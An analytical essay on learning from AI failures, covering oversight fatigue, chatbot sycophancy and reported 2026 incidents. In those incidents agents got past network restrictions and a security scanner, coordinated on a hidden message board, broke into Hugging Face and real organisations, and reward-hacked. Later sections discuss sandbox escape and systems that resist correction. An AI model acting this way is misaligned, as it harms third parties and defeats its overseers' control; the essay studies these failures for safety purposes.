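In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Users can also judge a plan by what they want, which they understand well, whereas judging a command may require technical knowledge they have never learned.

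### Bainbridge's irony

Approval fatigue sets in over hours, but users may also lose skill over months or years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Neely (2026) summarises her point in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, better automation gives its operators less practice at handling critical moments.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 20. Someone who supervises ten tasks a day will encounter one every other day and get plenty of practice at spotting them. If a better model makes a serious mistake only once in 2,000 tasks, she will encounter one about every 200 working days. By then she may have stopped looking, or forgotten what to look for.

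She may still have fewer accidents overall because the agent is better. If she used to catch 80% of the serious mistakes and now catches only 5%, the number she misses could still fall from one in 100 tasks to about one in 2,100. Her weaker supervision becomes a problem if her employer gives the agent more dangerous work on the assumption that she still catches 80%, or if the remaining mistakes are the most harmful ones.

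Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make this problem severe, because long use of them weakens the critical thinking that supervision requires. Users have to check a long piece of work they did not do themselves. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, a Polish summary of the paper, explains that overloaded users start to rely on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing as a sign that the work is correct.

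Mitchell and her colleagues want developers to design agents that keep their supervisors thinking, for example by having users state their reasons before they approve something important. This would slow people down, and they might learn to type the same reason every time. The paper draws on earlier research into automation, not an experiment of its own, so the proposal still needs testing. Researchers could repeat the planted command experiment with one group that has to give reasons and another that only has to click to approve.

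A user's skill may go out of date even if she keeps practising. If she has learned where one model tends to fail, she may look in the wrong places when its successor fails differently, much as pilots carry mental models from an old aircraft to a new one.

### Can colleagues catch what users miss?

In many software companies, each change to the code is reviewed by a colleague who did not work with the AI agent and may look at the result more critically. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. The average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%, and the share sent back almost doubled, according to Infobae's news report on the study, *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores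 y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

So these reviewers were checking at least some of the agents' work. They may have sent more back because the code was worse, or because they trusted it less. Either way, their effort may not have been enough. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company whose software tracks engineering work. Individual developers kept their gains in output, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. The figures don't show how many of the extra bugs came from AI, and Faros has a commercial interest in the subject.

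Organisations are also letting agents do more without anyone's approval. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Of those surveyed, 84% said they could see how their AI systems accessed data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Without a full record of agents' actions, an organisation can't count the mistakes its staff have missed, so it has little chance of finding out whether their supervision is improving.

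## What have AI developers learned from failures in early use?

AI developers usually keep transcripts of what their models did in training and tests, so after a failure they can find out when it began. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did this, and both found that the problem had started weeks or months before they understood it.

Some of these failures came from inexperience with a model, and others from inexperience in running tests on it. Developers sometimes didn't know what a model could do, a problem that calls for stronger safeguards. At other times they knew what it could do but left a safeguard off by mistake, which calls for someone to check the setup. Both mistakes have sometimes occurred in the same test.

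### Bing and GPT-4o

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of people try a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Microsoft expected them to ask search questions, but some talked to the chatbot for hours. In long conversations the chatbot insulted and threatened people, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Users posted these conversations online, so Microsoft heard about the problem within days. In its review of the first week, the company wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for entertainment.

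Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, then raised the limit in steps over the following months. The limit kept the chatbot to conversations it handled well, but did not fix the fault. There had also been a warning in November 2022, when a user complained on a Microsoft forum about rude replies from a test version.

OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was harder to see in any single conversation. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

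OpenAI explained in May that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards, which had probably weakened the influences that kept flattery in check. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It then added one. In August 2025 it reported that on prompts designed to invite flattery, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5.

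### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that some of the company's staff began using in spring 2026. It was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The usual tests had not shown how it would behave when it met an obstacle. It often looked for a way round, whereas earlier models generally stopped and went back to the user.

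In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. But the model was working on a public contest whose entrants were asked to post on the website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its internet access, then posted there. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-breaking entries. In another case, the model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own.

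OpenAI noticed the misbehavior because only a few people were using the model and the company was monitoring it. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole task instead of one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

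One of those misses looks more like a near miss. The model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and it did nothing only because it timed out. The harmless outcome is not evidence that little was at stake, though OpenAI may be right about that. People in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments made the mistake of judging by the outcome when they rated a lucky manager as highly as a successful one.

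OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. That is a short period, and OpenAI did not publish how many tasks it covered. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that OpenAI did not disclose the GitHub post until at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematical work.

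### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The day after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had left out safeguards it applies to customers' models. OpenAI expected the tests to be safe because each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed-off virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents.

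The trouble had begun in training, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software on 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the note-leaving and the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced it to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

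A week later, heavy activity by the agents put the store out of service. The security team found that agents had taken control of it. The team closed the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the store. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had set up another message board and were online again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

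Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had already worked out how to get their test answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer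 to check how they had got the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so this effort could not have improved their scores.

Part of the failure came from inexperience with the model. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together on a shared task, and thinks this is how agents with separate tasks came to cooperate without permission. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as the training run went on. The model was learning, among other things, how to get out while the people running the tests were still gaining experience.

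OpenAI's inexperience in running such tests contributed at least as much. The tests included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's coding agents, but not in these tests. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Vaughan found the same kind of structural secrecy at NASA.

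OpenAI had probably restored its long-running model, with the new monitor, before the attack began. So one part of the company had already learned that a persistent model needs monitoring throughout a task, while another was testing one without that protection.

After the attack, OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly and began training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or training. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood in August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By August, however, OpenAI had used hindsight to make the system better at spotting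 this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June they had let the test continue.

The outside investigators could not determine whether these changes are enough. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. Their agreement excluded the company's response and planned remedies.

### Anthropic's open gate

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in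 which a model had gone online and broken into one of three real organisations.

Four of the six runs belonged to the incident with the most serious impact, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems then installed.

 

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents either. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

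Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. The models had been told that everything was simulated, so they arguably had reason to believe it. If so, the problem would be inexperience in running tests, and the remedy would be to block internet access during them. But in early August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a test in which testers had deliberately given it access.

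In a later assessment, Anthropic changed its mind and concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

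Anthropic was also somewhat reassured in July because its newest model, an internal one, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. The researchers later reran that model from points in the same transcript, and in most of the reruns it carried on attacking. They now think the model may have stopped by luck in the original run, which made it look more careful than it was.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to check that a sandbox is sealed and a task is solvable, to tell the model which systems it may touch, and to monitor tests as they run. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos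 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

### Did the lessons hold?

On 20 September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI described its new precautions, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had disclosed the failure and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. Containment had failed again, but OpenAI responded much faster than it had in the summer.

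The table shows how long the developers took to respond to each failure whose dates are known.

| Failure | Began | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's long conversations | 7 February 2023 | Microsoft limits their length on 17 February | 10 days |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to withdraw the update on 28 April | 3 days |
| Agents leaving notes for each other | 12 May 2026 | OpenAI starts to stop the tests on 19 July | 68 days |
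| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic finds it in August | About 7 months |
| Agent querying an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI stops the run by 25 September | At most 5 days |

The public failures were discovered quickly because many users saw them and complained. Nobody reads most test transcripts, and Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them afterwards. Insults and flattery are also easier to recognise than an agent that has left its sandbox. The September response suggests that a developer can react quickly to a hidden failure once it knows what to look for, but a single case is weak evidence, and the table can't include failures that nobody has found yet.

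### What carries over to the next model

A developer that learns how one model fails will soon be running another. OpenAI released four GPT-5 models within about seven months, roughly one every ten weeks. METR's initial agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for eight weeks, so an investigation of that length could end just as the next model is released. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants such investigations to establish whether a developer's fixes would reliably address the root causes, and that it accepts a full investigation could take months.

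Some faults persist. One is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward in training without doing the task as intended. The shortcuts have become more elaborate and more dangerous over time. About a decade ago, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and the agent circled round collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Anthropic found reward hacking late in the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and has been building tools to detect it since. In February 2026 it still had to discard three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of the problem.

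Anthropic says much the same about the faults behind its own incidents. It had already described milder versions in its published reports on earlier models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had called price fixing unethical and then found excuses for doing it in a simulated business. But Anthropic had not yet seen how much harm such a fault could do once a capable agent was online.

Other problems were new, or became important only with newer models. A weak sandbox did not matter much while models stopped at the first obstacle. Anthropic had run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, so by the summer of 2026 its testers had good reason to feel experienced, but much of their experience was with less capable models. Unauthorised cooperation on the scale seen at OpenAI also seems to have been new, and Anthropic found no sign of it in its own four incidents.

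Whether a fault returns may depend more on the tasks used to train a model than on the model's generation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems far more than it had before this training. A fault that a developer has removed could therefore return if flawed tasks get into the next round of training. This is a real possibility because by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of the tasks it was using. Staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms.

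The evidence that corrections carry over is weaker. Biased reasoning of the kind seen in the incidents has generally declined across Anthropic's released models, though Mythos 5 is an exception, and the company thinks better training tasks may be the reason. In a separate experiment, Claude developed methods for correcting such faults, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. It also noted that some failures may be too rare or too recent for anyone to have a test for them.

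Lessons about procedure should carry over to new models better than lessons about a particular model. A developer that has learned to check whether a sandbox is sealed can check this for every model it builds. But procedures can go out of date. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

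### What incident counts can show

A reliable accident rate for AI systems would make it easier to tell whether developers are learning. Several public lists record incidents, but they rarely include how much the systems were used. If reported incidents triple in a year, the accident rate has fallen by 70% if use of AI agents grew tenfold, but risen by 50% if use only doubled.

Anthropic's review is a rare case in which a developer published both the number of incidents and the number of runs, and it shows how much the rate depends on the denominator. Six runs out of 141,006 is about four in 100,000. But those 141,006 were runs in which a model *could* have reached the internet, and the risk arose only in those that actually had a connection. If there were 1,000 of these, the rate would be 0.6%. Dividing all seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives a rate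 nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, even though the models' behavior is the same.

The numerator, the number of incidents, is just as hard to pin down. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, 700 agents or 41 servers. Anthropic's total went from zero to three to four because the company looked harder, though no new failures had occurred. Other developers looked too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing. A chart of disclosures would show a sudden wave of accidents that summer, partly because companies were searching more carefully.

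Dates can also mislead. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had reached incident number 1,697. Its latest additions included a 2024 knife attack that the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan, a police officer's misuse of a licence-plate reader, which a local station had reported in 2022, and an AI note-taker's false record that a patient used illegal drugs. A combined count of such different incidents is little help in judging whether any one kind of system is becoming safer.

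Developers also have no agreed rule about what to report. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written thousands of messages on a German wiki. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company said there was no clear industry standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of an ordinary security breach. The law may not fill this gap. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks even the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified as a reportable incident under the laws passed in California, New York and Illinois.

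Counts still give a minimum number of failures and can show that a known fault has returned. One well-documented case is also enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen. A developer could make its counts much more informative by publishing how many runs it searched, how it searched them, and how many of the failures its own monitoring caught before an outsider did.

Relying on developers to report incidents would not work for every system. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that a company that releases a model for anyone to download and run has difficulty observing what goes wrong. They want the businesses that build and run products on such models to report incidents as well. They also suggest making reports less burdensome to file, since New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

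## Should advanced AI be deployed early so that people can learn from it?

Using a new AI system can reveal faults that its developer's tests miss, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. This is a good reason to start using new systems early, while they are still fairly weak. But people can't learn from a failure they can't recover from, and AI systems are becoming more capable of causing such a failure.

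### The case for trial and error

OpenAI follows a policy of *iterative deployment*, which means it releases successive AI systems and improves the safeguards in response to problems that emerge in use. *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's early 2025 statement, explains the reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, people could practise only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before. It adds that gradual releases give society time to adapt and let people enjoy the benefits sooner.

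OpenAI's statement has more caveats than its critics usually mention. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some future model may be too risky to release in the normal way. In that case, OpenAI might give only trusted users access to the model, or release tools the model had made instead of the model itself.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objects to the company's statement about its own history. He regards GPT-2 as an early case of iterative deployment because OpenAI released it in four steps over nine months, with a larger version each time. Fortune (2025) reports his worry that the statement inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This burden of proof matters because a model with a long clean record can still have a rare but serious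 fault, so a developer that waits for proof of danger will often release one with such a fault.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can meet that demand, because people discover many harms only by trying. The demand also prevents people from discovering things that would have made them safer. For example, rejecting a new drug because it may kill some patients can leave others to die of the disease it treats. Those deaths are harder to see than deaths from the drug, because nobody can name the patients it would have saved.

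Wildavsky supported precautions against particular dangers that people understood well. For other dangers he preferred *resilience*, the ability to recover from whatever happens, because money spent on preventing the wrong disaster can't be used to deal with the one that occurs.

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing automated cars on American roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of the report's hundreds of scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over 30 years. Human drivers keep killing people during the wait, and the cars keep improving once they are in use. But even without improving, cars only 10% safer would save 2,000 lives a year if they took over half the driving in a country with 40,000 annual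 road deaths.

This calculation is hard to repeat for a general-purpose AI system. Kalra and Groves could compare the deaths from deploying self-driving cars early with the deaths from waiting, and a bad car kills a few people at a time. Nobody has a comparable figure for the lives lost by delaying a new AI model, or for how much damage a thousand cooperating agents might do. The early policy in Kalra and Groves also starts only when the cars are already safer than human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock found that proving this could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

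Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have time to learn because new technologies spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the factories around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in work where mistakes have serious consequences, because hospitals and banks will want evidence of reliability first. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, and they warn that trying to restrict AI to a few organisations would leave society dependent on those organisations not making a mistake.

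Slow adoption of AI is more reassuring about the risks from customers' use than about the risks from developers' own work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks made no difference.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks trial and error will fail for the most dangerous systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he accepts that researchers would probably solve *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue what people intend, eventually if they could fail as often as they liked. However, he expects that an AI system above some level of ability could kill everyone, and would if its goals were wrong. He therefore thinks alignment has to work on what he calls the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that powerful.

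Practice on weaker systems does not remove this difficulty. Researchers can check that a method works on a system that could not defeat them, but they then have to rely on it with one that could. That critical try takes place outside the operating envelope, where they have had no practice.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he argued that people could learn a good deal from earlier failures, because weaker systems may deceive their users or cheat in training in ways researchers can study and correct.

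They disagree largely about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. If abilities grow in small steps, the last system too weak to cause a catastrophe will closely resemble the first one that can, so most of what people learned from it will still apply. If abilities jump, those lessons may no longer apply. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that several of OpenAI's past models were already such jumps. He worries most about a new ability that makes the old safeguards useless and failures more dangerous at the same time. This is plausible, since an agent that becomes good at finding weaknesses in software is both harder to contain and more harmful once it gets out.

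Mowshowitz nevertheless supports iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He adds that ChatGPT taught people a great deal about AI but also set off a rush of spending on more powerful models, a drawback that OpenAI's statement omits. If a release speeds up the next generation of models, people have less time to apply what they learned from the current one. Wildavsky did not have to consider this problem, because testing a new drug does not usually make a more dangerous one arrive sooner.

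### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026 David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's current rules for managing severe risks. In the essay, excerpted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, but that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

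His examples are the attack on Hugging Face in July and the failure in September, when a model in training got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI had tightened its security between the two incidents. In September its monitoring system alerted the staff, but it was also supposed to stop the model automatically and did not.

Robinson then refers to a warning from Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Asianet Newsable quotes Robinson as writing, "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over." His conclusion depends on that warning, so someone who thinks such a loss of control is impossible, or decades away, could accept everything he says about periodic failures and still prefer to learn from them.

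Robinson wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI would not disagree in principle, since it claimed in its 2025 statement to borrow layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power. Robinson complains that the company hasn't done this, and says he never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

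AI developers could learn from aviation and nuclear power, but both industries learned partly through trial and error. Airlines learned about metal fatigue from the Comet, and American nuclear operators reformed after Three Mile Island. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* notes that thousands of people died before industries learned lessons of this kind. Robinson asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*), which neither industry achieved. He might reply that they could learn this way because the world could recover from any one crash or meltdown. He thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown.

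Both of his examples also happened in training or tests, so the same failures could have occurred even if OpenAI had never released those models to the public. His essay therefore supports being more careful while building and testing powerful systems, as well as before selling them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, and that it is improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. There is some evidence that it does hold models back. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in late September the company dropped a planned release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. But the company made that decision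 after it had trained the model, and a model can cause harm before then.

OpenAI had also defended its method on 20 July, writing that its experience with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That experience is a fair example of the method working, since the company repaired the safeguards before more people used the model. The same day it published this, OpenAI's staff found the Hugging Face credentials that its agents had stolen.

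### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that change has become slow and expensive. For example, a company that replaces its customer service staff with an AI agent could easily reverse the decision in the first week. If it discovers a serious fault in the agent three years later, the staff who knew how to do the work may have left.

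Early deployment provides evidence about a technology while it is still easy to change, but each release also makes more people dependent on it. Early deployment therefore helps with Collingridge's dilemma only if people learn faster than they become dependent. Collingridge himself advised favoring technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls a related problem for governments the *evidence dilemma*. If a government acts before the evidence about a risk is strong, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits, it may be too late to prepare, particularly if AI improves suddenly. Companies can reduce the dilemma by publishing what they learn from deployment, but they cannot remove it, because the evidence will always be about existing systems.

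The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel suggests admitting that introducing such a technology is an experiment, and judging it as one. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he defines an experimental technology as one that has been used too little for anyone to reliably assess its risks and benefits from experience. He adapts 16 conditions from the ethics of medical research. Some limit harm. People should first use any other reasonable way of getting the same knowledge, then contain the risks, monitor what happens, expand deliberately, avoid becoming locked in to the technology, and be able and willing to stop. Others are about fairness. The people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it.

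In its July tests, OpenAI did not contain the agents, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part and had no way to withdraw. Chatbots are better in this respect because users can stop using them, although many may not realise that the developer is learning from their conversations.

The dispute over early deployment is mainly about whether people can learn from it safely, which is a separate question from whether the experiment is fair. A company could satisfy most of van de Poel's conditions about fairness and still learn nothing, or it could learn safely from people who never consented.

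### Five conditions for learning safely

Wildavsky's opponents had already noticed that trial and error suits some technologies better than others. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that it was unsuitable for nuclear power because errors have to be small, and people have to be able to recognise and correct them quickly. A reactor accident could be very large, and harm from radiation might take decades to appear. Together with the later arguments about AI, his objection suggests five conditions under which early use can teach people safely:

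- People survive the failures and keep the ability to respond to them.
- Somebody notices the failures soon after they happen.
- Investigators can trace each failure to a cause.
- The cause tells them something about the next system as well as the present one.
- The developer corrects the fault before many more people use the system or it gets wider powers.

These conditions work together. The airline industry can survive a crash, find the faulty part and replace it in hundreds of similar aircraft. If the part were in only one aircraft, or nobody could identify it, the industry would learn much less from the deaths.

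Chatbots meet most of these conditions. The insults from Bing's chatbot did little lasting harm. Users soon noticed both the insults and GPT-4o's flattery, and the developers responded within days. OpenAI found a probable cause for the flattery and tested later models for it.

Even so, a failure that society survives can still kill individuals. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversations. Harm that develops slowly in private is also much harder to notice than an insult, and when a vulnerable person gets worse, it may be impossible to establish how much the chatbot contributed. The last condition is also only weakly met, since a popular chatbot may already have hundreds of millions of users when its developer changes it. The developer can withdraw a version that runs on its own computers,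 but not a model that people have downloaded.

Whether to deploy AI agents early depends largely on what they can access. An agent that can only read one person's calendar can do little damage, but the same model with access to a hospital's network could stop treatment. Organisations have so far survived the break-ins by agents, but that is no reassurance about what agents could do elsewhere.

People have also been slow to notice what agents do. Bot Mutiny has reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. An organisation that still has to search its records on that scale doesn't yet know how many failures it has had. Monitoring may also become harder. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in September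 that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Written reasoning is often the best evidence of why an agent did something, so this change makes failures harder to trace as well as to notice.

Agents misbehave often enough for researchers to study the problem without millions of customers. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, a hundred sealed tests would usually produce at least one attempt, while a million runs in ordinary use would produce about 15,000. The rate in ordinary use would probably be lower, since such tests tend to invite misbehavior, but it is still better to learn about a common fault in a small trial than in a large one.

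Developers have often failed to correct agents' faults before going further. OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding the message board, and many organisations now let agents take actions that used to need a person's approval. If use grows faster than people learn, the number of accidents can rise even as the agents improve. Early use can still meet the five conditions if agents have narrow powers, but not if they get wide access at once, because the developer then discovers the faults and suffers their worst effects at the same time.

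### Systems that could resist correction

If an AI system managed to hide its faults, copy itself to other computers, or stop people from changing it or turning it off, people could no longer correct it. Yudkowsky describes this situation.

The other conditions would fail too. A system that recognised a test could behave well until it had a real chance to escape, so its record would look the same as a safe system's. It could also write misleading explanations of its actions for investigators to find. People would learn little from good behaviour by weaker systems, because those systems may have been unable to resist.

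But a system may try to resist before it can succeed. If staff catch a clumsy attempt in a sealed environment, the failure is survivable and perhaps the most informative kind. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depends on there being enough such failures. There may be few if systems learn to hide their intentions before they try anything, or if developers train away clumsy attempts but leave skilful ones.

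A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose that developers build ten generations of AI, and each has a 2% chance of an irreversible failure. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

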